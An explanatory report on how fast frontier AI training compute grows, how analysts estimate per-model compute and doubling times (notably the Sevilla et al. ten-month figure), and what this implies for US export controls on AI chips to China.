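# How fast training compute for frontier AI grows, and whether that supports export controls on AI chips

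## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform while an AI model learns from data. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute has grown enormously since 2012, when a developer could train a leading model on two chips. By 2025, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), training clusters had grown to hundreds of thousands of chips.

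Export controls are government rules that require a licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad, or forbid the sale. In October 2022 the United States used them to stop the sale of the most capable AI chips to China, and it has revised the rules several times since. Defenders of the controls often argue that if the compute needed to train a leading model keeps multiplying, a country that cannot buy the chips will fall further behind every year. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the compute used to train the largest models doubled about every ten months, and newer estimates show faster growth.

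### What training compute covers, and why it grew

An AI model needs data, algorithms and compute, and people with the skill to combine them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, divide the work into development and deployment. During development, the model processes large amounts of data and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Pretraining comes first and uses large bodies of text. Post-training covers the rest of development, including reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives a score. Inference compute is the arithmetic the model does to produce answers once it is in use. One answer takes much less compute than a training run, but models produce so many answers that most AI compute already went to inference when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

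Figures for training compute normally cover only the final training run, not the experiments and failed attempts before it. This is because developers rarely publish how much compute the earlier work used, according to *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the Sevilla study by Epoch AI, the research group that maintains its data. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, put the final run of a leading model at tens of millions of dollars and the full cost, with experiments and earlier runs, at around $100 million.

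Developers spent this money because more compute reliably gave better models. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", that researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge into AI systems, and that simple methods with more compute had repeatedly overtaken them. Scaling laws later put numbers on the pattern. In its simplest form such a law reads

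L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the model's error in predicting the next word of a text, C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers find by experiment. Every tenfold increase in C shrinks L by the same proportion. If b were 0.05, for instance, ten times the compute would cut the error by about 11%, and the next 11% would take ten times as much again. A developer who wants steady gains has to keep multiplying its compute, which helps to explain why the growth has been exponential.

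Better chips account for only part of the growth in training compute. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months, while the computing power a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years. Larger budgets and more chips made up the difference, which is why access to chips in bulk matters so much to the argument for export controls.

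### Why governments aim at chips

A government that wants to slow a foreign developer could try to restrict any of the inputs, but most are hard to control. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Talent is also hard to control, because officials cannot measure it reliably and civil liberties rightly limit what they may do about it.

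Chips are physical objects, so whoever holds one can keep others from using it, and two users cannot use the same computing power at the same time. Officials can count chips, measure their speed, and often find them, since tens of thousands of chips in one place need a large building and tens of megawatts of electricity. Production is also unusually concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. A rule that binds a handful of firms can therefore reach most of the world's supply.

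A second reason is specific to China. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation, and trails only in computing hardware. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* makes the point more mildly, describing compute as one of the few inputs that are both scarce and controllable through the supply chain.

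Controlling chip shipments is easier than controlling access to computing, though, because a company in one country can rent chips in another and use them over the internet. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that issues the controls, released a rule on such rentals. BIS (2026) described the aim as bringing remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese companies.

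### The argument in four premises

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) paper by Barath Harithas, sets out the growth argument at length. Harithas holds that the controls are mainly about AI and only secondarily about semiconductors. Training GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI), and a single leading model could take millions by 2030. In the near term, he argues, China can gather enough chips for a competitive training run through smuggling, from its own factories, and by buying chips that Nvidia weakened to comply with the rules. He expects these sources to fall short once a competitive run needs millions of chips. McGuire also argues from growth, citing an increase of 4.2 times a year since 2018, and concludes that China's shortage will become more acute. RAND is more guarded, saying that if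 current trends continue, the controls "may eventually bite harder".

Four separate premises carry this argument:

1. The compute used to train frontier models grows fast.
2. Capability follows compute, so a developer with far less of it will have weaker models.
3. A developer denied chips cannot make up the loss by other means.
4. The rules do deny that developer the chips.

In this report, a frontier model is one that was among the largest by training compute when it was released. Sources use different cut-offs, and may count the top five or the top ten.

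The growth rate bears directly on only the first premise. If researchers knew the rate exactly, they would know how much compute next year's largest models will use. They would still need separate evidence for each of the other questions: how much better those models will be, whether someone could match them with less compute, and how many chips get past the export controls.

In a Hudson Institute text, David Feith calls compute the likely decisive factor in the US-China contest because frontier AI increasingly benefits from scale. Scaling laws lend this some support, but they predict a model's error on its training task, not its ability to do a particular job, such as solving a mathematics problem. That ability can appear abruptly as models grow. Researchers disagree about how much of the abruptness is real and how much comes from tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. Either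 way, the gain in usefulness from ten times the compute is not known in advance.

The claim that nothing can replace the missing chips has drawn the most public challenge. In late 2024 and early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that seemed to match a leading American one, OpenAI's o1, at a fraction of the computing cost. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how critics of the controls took this as proof that frontier AI does not require huge quantities of the newest hardware. Several substitutes are possible:

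- Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that let a model reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute takes account of it: training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. If methods have become four times as efficient, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 4 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute.
- Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that the second developer avoids part of the first one's expense.
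- An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. A developer who starts from such a model does not have to repeat its pretraining.
- A country can also make its own chips, even if they are slower or fewer.

Better methods do not by themselves close the gap between two developers, because the one with more chips also gains from any improvement that both know about. But better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a developer with fewer chips can later reach what was once the frontier. Scharre argues that denying a developer new hardware opens a growing gap in relative capability, but delays any particular capability by only a few years, provided that new methods remain widely available. Someone who wants to keep a lead may therefore read the same evidence differently from someone who wants to keep a dangerous ability out of reach.

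A compute gap is the ratio between the compute two developers or countries can use. A capability lag is the number of months between one developer reaching a level of performance and another matching it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement would widen the compute gap between the United States and China in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times, but this does not show how many months Chinese models would lag. The size of a compute gap also depends on the unit. Counting chips treats weak and strong ones alike, so analysts often convert to H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts the largest known AI data centre at 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

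Whether the rules deny China the chips depends on more than the text of the regulations. Smuggling and the rental of chips abroad have both weakened the controls, and the US government sometimes relaxes them. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the best chip then allowed.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that the controls hold a developer back. Whether a government should want that despite the drawbacks is a separate question that compute growth rates cannot settle, and much of the present dispute is about those drawbacks. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many of the policy's supporters see a limited period in which the American lead in compute could prove decisive, because AI may soon help build its own successors. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen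 Huang and others answer that tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips and give up the chance to keep it dependent on American ones.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Some sources give growth as a factor per year and others as a doubling time, and the two are easy to convert. Let g be the factor by which compute multiplies in a year. After t months it has multiplied by g^(t/12). The doubling time T is the number of months at which this equals 2:

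g^(T/12) = 2

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives (T/12) × ln g = ln 2, and therefore

T = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

Conversely, g = 2^(12/T). Epoch AI gives its trends in both forms, so they can be used to check the conversion. It finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, which converts to a doubling time of 5.2 months, the figure on the dashboard. It reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and doubles every 9 months, which also matches the formula. McGuire's factor of 4.2 a year converts to a doubling time of 5.8 months.

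| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | about 11.5 times | about 42 billion times |
| 5.2 months | about 5 times | about 9 million times |
| 10 months | about 2.3 times | about 4,100 times |

The 3.4-month figure comes from a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI, which covered models from 2012 to 2018. The ten-month figure comes from Sevilla and colleagues, who applied it to "large-scale models", meaning models trained with far more compute than others released around the same time.

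The gap between a doubling time of 5.2 months and one of 10 months compounds. After one year the two estimates of training compute differ by a factor of about two, and after three years by a factor of ten. Over ten years, a 10-month doubling time gives 12 doublings, or growth of 4,096 times, while a 5.2-month doubling time gives about 23 doublings, or growth of roughly 9 million times.

For a country without access to new chips, the choice of growth rate matters a great deal. Suppose a developer has exactly enough compute today to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, and its supply never grows. After three years, it would have about a twelfth of the compute the frontier requires if that requirement doubles every ten months, but less than a hundredth if it doubles every 5.2 months. No real country's supply is quite so fixed, and China makes its own chips, but the example shows how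 much the argument depends on the doubling time, which published estimates put at anything from 3.4 to 10 months.

Some of that spread is only apparent, because the figures measure different things. Scharre's 2024 report, for example, gives a doubling time of ten months for the dollar cost of training the largest models and seven months for their compute. A hurried reader could mistake the ten-month figure for confirmation of the 2022 estimate.

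## Estimating the compute behind one model

Every growth rate for training compute depends on estimates for individual models. A few developers publish a total, but for most models someone outside the company has to estimate it, either by counting the arithmetic operations the training required or by calculating how many the chips could have performed in the time they ran. Both methods remain standard, and Sevilla and colleagues trace them to the 2018 analysis by Amodei and Hernandez.

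### Counting operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in the training data, the model first makes a prediction, a step called the forward pass. It multiplies each parameter by some input and adds the result to a running sum, so the forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter.

The training software then works backwards through the model's layers to find how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes two calculations per layer, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters. The other finds how it depends on the layer's input, which the software needs before it can move on to the preceding layer. Each costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds another 4 FLOP per parameter and the total comes to 6:

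C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, counting repeats.

OpenAI's GPT-3 is the textbook case, because Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, published both inputs. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens,

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

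"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" lists GPT-3's training compute as 3.14 × 10^23 floating-point operations. The calculation leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to the others around it. Attention typically took less than 10% of the compute in the paper's models.

The formula assumes that every token passes through every parameter, and in a mixture-of-experts model that is not so. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component sends each token to only a few of them. The idle experts do no arithmetic for that token, so N has to be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek (2024) reports that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and that pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives

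6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Someone who used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 times too much.

The rule's estimate is slightly low here. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by DeepSeek's engineers, puts training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion under the rule. Attention probably accounts for much of the difference. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, the paper's figure comes to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 13% more than the rule gives.

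### Counting chips and hours

The other method needs no knowledge of the model at all:

C ≈ number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for how many FLOP a chip can do per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak the training run achieves. It always falls well short of 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and some of the work does not divide evenly among them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how its database works, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Some runs fall outside that range, with estimates of 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

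DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips and reports 2.664 million chip-hours. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower connections between chips. In the 16-bit number format common in AI training, that peak is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At full speed the chips would therefore have done

(2.664 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

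The operation count was 3.3 × 10^24, which matches the chip-hour estimate if utilisation was about 35%. An analyst who had only the chip-hours and assumed 30–50% utilisation would have come reasonably close, with an estimate of 2.8–4.7 × 10^24 operations.

Zhao and colleagues later published a measured utilisation of 38.9%. Multiplying the full-speed figure by this gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the total calculated from their compute per token. The match is weak confirmation, because engineers calculate utilisation by dividing an operation count by the full-speed figure. DeepSeek's hours, tokens and speeds are consistent with one another, but an outsider cannot tell from the arithmetic whether they are true.

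The number format is a common source of error. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in an 8-bit format, for which the chip's peak speed is higher. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a peak of 1.513 × 10^15 FLOP per second for such runs. An analyst who combined that peak with the 35% utilisation above would overestimate V3's training compute by half. MedBERT's developers reported the chip and training time for their small medical model, but not the number format. Epoch AI estimates that the format could change the answer by a factor of four.

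When both methods are possible, Epoch AI prefers to count operations, since hardware estimates usually require guessing utilisation. In its study of what drives compute growth, Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

### When developers publish neither

Training compute is easy to estimate for GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3 because their developers published the inputs. The leading American companies have largely stopped publishing them, so estimates for their recent models rely on indirect evidence. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP to train, based on comments from Anthropic suggesting that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". For Claude Opus 4, it estimated 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, based on the probable compute of a smaller Claude model.

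Where even remarks of this kind are missing, compute has to be estimated from test scores. Epoch AI takes models whose compute is known, fits a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, and uses the curves to infer the unknown model's compute from its scores. It checked the method by hiding the compute of known models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Those for three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V2 and Alibaba's two Qwen models, were all too high, with DeepSeek-V2's 4.6 times too high. Three models are too few to establish a bias, but overestimates make sense for a developer that gets unusually good results from little compute. Such errors could lead analysts to underestimate how well developers short of chips can compensate with better methods.

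These estimates also cannot be used as evidence that capability rises with compute, because they are calculated by assuming that it does. Epoch AI advises leaving them out of any analysis of that relationship.

Estimates from different kinds of indirect evidence can differ considerably, as they do for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated from the model's test scores that training took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI used satellite images and other evidence about a Microsoft data centre to estimate that the model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 30% utilisation, those ranges imply 9 × 10^25 to 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, all of which is above the estimate from test scores.

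### Reinforcement learning and the GPT-5 estimate

The 6 × N × D rule works for pretraining because D is a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data by attempting each task many times. Every token it generates requires a forward pass, even in attempts that training then discards. To estimate this compute, an outsider would need to know how many attempts the model made, how long they were, and how many it learned from, which developers seldom disclose.

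Chip-hours are also less useful for estimating reinforcement learning compute, because generating text keeps chips further below their peak than pretraining does. Denain and Wu therefore had to assume a lower utilisation for reinforcement learning. Developers sometimes give a ratio. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3. But the Grok 3 figure is unpublished, so the Grok 4 figure can't be calculated from the ratio.

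Until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, so an analyst who ignored post-training underestimated total compute by about 1%. That changed with reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites an estimate that developers could multiply this kind of post-training compute by ten every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, and GPT-5 came out eleven months after this shift began.

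Epoch AI's conclusion about GPT-5 is accordingly a comparison: the model very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put its effort into post-training a smaller model. Turning that into a number is much harder. OpenAI has not said how large the pretraining run was, but suppose it was on the scale of the earlier GPT-4o, for which Epoch AI gives 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The effect of the post-training share is then easy to see:

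| Assumed post-training compute | Resulting range for the whole run | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 1.0 to 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 |
| 1% to 30% of pretraining | 1.0 to 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 |
| 1% to 100% of pretraining | 1.0 to 10 × 10^25 FLOP | 10 |

The middle row uses the share that Epoch AI allowed for OpenAI's first reasoning models. The uncertainty doubles in the last row, and the top of the range exceeds the lower estimate for GPT-4.5. So even the ranking of the two models depends partly on this share, which only OpenAI knows.

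Some compute is hard to assign to a single model. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a large model that generated its training data. DeepSeek-V3's post-training, for example, took 5,000 chip-hours, less than 0.2% of the total, but it drew on reasoning distilled from one of the company's R1 models. The V3 figure excludes the compute used to train that R1 model.

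### What the final run leaves out

Developers spend far more on the work that leads up to the final training run than on the run itself. That work includes running smaller experiments, generating synthetic data and training models they never release.

The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. Press reports based on investor documents from September 2024 put its spending that year at $3 billion for training compute and $1.8 billion for inference, plus a $1 billion charge for research compute whose cost was spread over several years. These figures are partly projections because the documents predate the end of the year. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, which puts research compute at $2 billion and all research and development compute at $5 billion. The final training runs of the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million, so experiments and other development work took about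 two-thirds of its total compute spending.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed comparable figures when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Denain and Wu estimated what their final runs had cost:

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
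| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These are shares of spending. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher.

A company denied chips therefore needs several times the compute of a final run if it has to find out for itself what works, but much less if it can learn that from others. Denain and Wu looked for signs of such learning, reasoning that companies behind the frontier should use a larger share of their compute for final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

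The same distinction applies to DeepSeek, which critics of the export controls cite for its low costs. DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and said this excluded earlier research and experiments. If final training runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's compute spending as at the three companies in the table, its full compute bill would have been between $25 million and $58 million.

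The compute used in final training runs can fall even as total development compute rises. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop, because OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A chart of final runs would show a fall in a year when OpenAI's need for chips grew quickly.

### How large the errors are

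Sevilla and colleagues allowed for an error of a factor of two either way in each model's compute. Epoch AI, which has since expanded their dataset to thousands of models, now grades its entries. Each grade stands for a 90% interval, meaning that the true value should fall inside it nine times out of ten:

| Label | Error allowed either way | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | Published figures, or chip-hours with only utilisation assumed |
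| Likely | 10 times | An important detail missing, such as the number format |
| Speculative | 31 times | Plausible ranges for unpublished hardware and training time |

Epoch AI gives GPT-4, probably the most discussed model of its generation, as an example of an entry it labels speculative. The label can overstate the uncertainty about compute because it reflects the least certain of the model's compute, parameter count and dataset size. Developers can estimate compute far more accurately because they have their own logs. Guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued under the EU's AI Act let developers estimate training compute from either hardware or architecture, and PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the estimate must be accurate within 30%.

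If compute doubles every ten months, an error of a factor of two in a model's estimate misplaces it on the trend by ten months. A factor of three misplaces it by 16 months, and a factor of 31 by more than four years. Independent errors partly cancel when a trend includes many models, but errors in the same direction do not. Leaving out post-training could cause errors in the same direction. If analysts omit it while its share of total compute rises, they will underestimate growth.

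In mid-2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly 1,600 times the compute used to train GPT-3. This figure is also an inference. Epoch AI estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. At 30–50% of the H100's peak 16-bit speed, that many hours would yield 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the published figure implies either an unusually efficient run or some use of a faster number format. Grok 4 may also have remained the largest known run for a year only because nobody published enough about later models to estimate their compute.

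## How the ten-month figure was obtained

Researchers calculate a growth rate by plotting each model's estimated training compute against its release date and fitting a line. The result depends heavily on which models and years they include. Before Sevilla and colleagues published their study in 2022, one analysis of the largest training runs had found a doubling time of 3.4 months, and another had found one of more than two years.

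### Two earlier answers

The 3.4-month figure comes from Amodei and Hernandez's *AI and compute* (OpenAI, 2018). They chose 15 systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate how much. The series began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image classifier trained on two graphics processors in under a week. It ended in late 2017 with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind programs that learned board games by playing against themselves. From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, compute grew 300,000-fold, or about 18 doublings in five years. OpenAI cautioned against being confident that this growth would stop in the short term.

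Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, argued that OpenAI's trend had stopped around 2018. The compute of the largest known training run had grown by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. Staying on the trend would have required training a model with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, which Lyzhov expected to cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion. Sevilla and colleagues summarise the finding as a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020.

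That conclusion rested on a few large systems, and estimates for some of them varied widely. An earlier calculation put AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have kept growth roughly on OpenAI's trend. Lyzhov estimated 2 × 10^23. A commenter then pointed out that Lyzhov had confused chips with the boards that hold them, and corrected the figure to 6 × 10^22, a fortieth of the first estimate.

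The two analyses disagree mainly because the AlphaGo programs come at the end of OpenAI's series and at the start of Lyzhov's. In the dataset that Sevilla and colleagues later compiled, AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, used 22 times as much compute as the largest earlier system. AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, used twice as much as Master and remained the largest until August 2021. A reader made this point in reply to *Comparison to OpenAI’s AI and Compute*, a March 2022 post by Sevilla and colleagues, saying that these systems made the trend look steep when they were at its end and make it look shallow now that they are near its beginning.

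A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Six models are released a year apart, and their compute doubles exactly every six months, except that one model has 30 times as much compute as the pattern implies. The best-fitting line has a doubling time of 4.4 months if that model is the last of the six, and 9.2 months if it is the first.

### The dataset and the fit

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 "milestone systems" from 1952 to 2022, about eight times as many systems as Amodei and Hernandez. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also needed at least one mark of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or use in a notable product. Papers from 2020 onwards had had little time to gather citations, so the last two years of the ten-month trend depend on the authors' own judgement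 of which systems were important.

Sevilla and colleagues explain in their summary that they often assumed a utilisation of 10% when they knew only a system's chips and training time. OpenAI had usually assumed 33%, so the two teams' estimates for the same system could differ by a factor of three. This would not change the growth rate if such cases were spread evenly over the years, but it could if they clustered near the start or end of the period.

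The authors then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute:

log₁₀ C = p + s × t

Here C is a model's training compute, t is its publication date in years, and p and s are the constants that bring the line closest to the points. Compute grows by a factor of 10^s each year. With a slope s of 0.365, for example, it grows about 2.3 times a year and doubles every 9.9 months.

The researchers estimated the uncertainty in each slope with a bootstrap, which estimates the effect of chance by repeatedly redrawing the sample. A computer draws models at random from the original list to make a new list of the same length, allowing repeats, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. It then multiplies each compute value by a random factor between ½ and 2, to allow for errors in the estimates, and fits the line again. The researchers did this 1,000 times and reported the range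 containing the middle 95% of the results.

When a list has only 16 models, each one is missing from about 36% of the redrawn lists, so a single extreme system can widen the interval a good deal. The interval accounts for chance in the sample and independent errors in the compute values, but not for errors that all run in the same direction, or for the choice of which models to group together and where to start the line.

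### Three trends

The main results are these:

| Models | Period | Number of models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 months |
| Regular-scale | 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 months |
| Large-scale | September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 months |

Before 2010, training compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. OpenAI had found much the same for 1959 to 2012 in an addendum to its analysis. Training large models on graphics processors was already common by 2010, and compute grew much faster from about then. Moving the start of this faster period from 2010 to 2012 makes almost no difference to the result.

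The ten-month figure is the 9.9 months in the last row, rounded. Its interval is wide, ranging from 1.6-fold to 2.9-fold growth per year. Over five years, compute would increase 11-fold at the slow end, 67-fold at the central estimate, and about 220-fold at the fast end.

The largest models have the slower trend, but they started far higher, and the others were catching up. Between 2016 and 2022, the fitted line for large-scale models rose from 4 × 10^21 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, while the line for regular-scale models rose from 3 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^22. The ratio between them fell from about 1,300 to about 30. If both had kept their pace, regular-scale models would have used as much compute as the largest ones by about 2027. The two rates could not both have lasted much beyond that, which is a reason to be careful about extending the ten-month trend far past its data.

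### Which models count as large-scale

Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale models by eye, as the points that stood well above the rest of the plot. They then looked for a numerical rule that would reproduce the selection. The rule they settled on uses a Z-score, which measures how unusual a value is within its group:

Z = (log C − m) / d

Here m is the average of log C among models published around the same time, and d is the standard deviation, which measures how widely those values are spread. The paper gives the time window as a year and a half on either side in the text, but as two years in the table of definitions. A model counted as large-scale if its Z-score was at least 0.76.

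That threshold is low. If log compute followed a bell curve, with no separate group at the top, about 22% of models would pass it. In the fit for 2016 to 2022, 19 of 79 models (24%) passed. The score identifies models in the upper part of the range, but it cannot show that they form a separate group.

The authors' better evidence for a separate category is their belief that companies became willing around 2016 to spend far more on a few flagship projects. They cite rough outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. These amounts fall over time, so they fit a sudden jump in spending better than continued growth. The authors concede that an outsider cannot easily tell whether such projects were a new category or continued an old trend.

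They also tested how much the choice of threshold and starting date mattered:

| Period | Threshold | Number of models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 to 2022 | 0.76 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 months |
| 2016 to 2022 | 0.76 | 19 | 10.7 months | 7.9 to 25.6 months |
| 2016 to 2022 | 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 months | 7.8 to 19.5 months |
| 2016 to 2022 | 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months | 8.3 to 22.1 months |

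The central estimate is fairly stable. Lowering the threshold enough to double the number of models in the group changes it by less than two months. The upper end of the interval is much less stable. Starting the fit in 2016 puts it at a doubling time of 25.6 months, slightly slower than Moore's law, so that fit leaves open the possibility that the largest training runs grew no faster than chips improved.

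Something besides the starting date must also have changed between the first two rows, because a later start can only remove models, yet the list for 2016 onwards has three more. The paper does not explain the difference. Elsewhere it gives another version for the same years and threshold, with 20 models and a doubling time of 10.3 months. These differences don't move the estimate far from ten months, but they make the decimal place in "9.9" meaningless.

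### One trend or two

The data also fit a simpler account, in which there is no separate large-scale group and all milestone models follow one trend that slowed down. Sevilla and colleagues checked this by fitting their data over OpenAI's period, September 2012 to December 2017, and found a doubling time of 3.7 months for 31 models, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. OpenAI's figure of 3.4 months falls within that interval, so it was a fair description of those years. From December 2017 to February 2022, the doubling time for all models was 4.5 months.

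The authors preferred to explain the data with two trends. When they excluded the large-scale models, the rest showed no slowdown, with doubling times of 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and 4.2 months after. They also thought two trends better explained Lyzhov's finding that the single trend had failed to predict compute growth after 2017.

For the large-scale models alone, the split gives a strange result:

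| Period | Number of models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 to December 2017 | 7 | 3.0 months | 2.1 to 3.5 months |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 15 | 8.7 months | 5.4 to 14.6 months |
| Whole period | 19 | 10.7 months | 7.8 to 27.2 months |

Estimated growth over the whole period is slower than growth in either part. The trend line for the early years ends at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the level of AlphaGo Zero, and the line for the later years begins at about 10^22 FLOP, some 30 times lower. This drop makes a single line fitted to all the data less steep than either of the shorter lines.

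The ten-month figure therefore depends partly on how exceptional AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were. Under *Comparison to OpenAI's AI and Compute*, one author was sympathetic to the view that these two systems lie off the trend. The line also joins different kinds of system, since it starts with Go programs and all five models that had overtaken AlphaGo Zero by the end of 2021 were language models. Sevilla and colleagues found no consistent trend among systems for games, whereas compute for language models of all sizes doubled every 4.8 months between 2009 and 2022.

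### The authors' own doubts

Sevilla and colleagues wrote that because they had so few large-scale models, the apparent slowdown "might be the result of noise". In their conclusion, they added that they were not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale models. The intervals give some support to this caution because they overlap: the one for large-scale models starts at 7.7 months, and the one for regular-scale models ends at 9.0.

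They also considered three possible causes of a real slowdown, which have quite different implications for later years. The global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 would have slowed growth only temporarily. Splitting one model across very many chips was difficult, but engineers could learn to do it. Cost would keep limiting growth unless returns rose to match. Companies might also have trained larger models without publishing them, in which case the slowdown would exist only in the public record.

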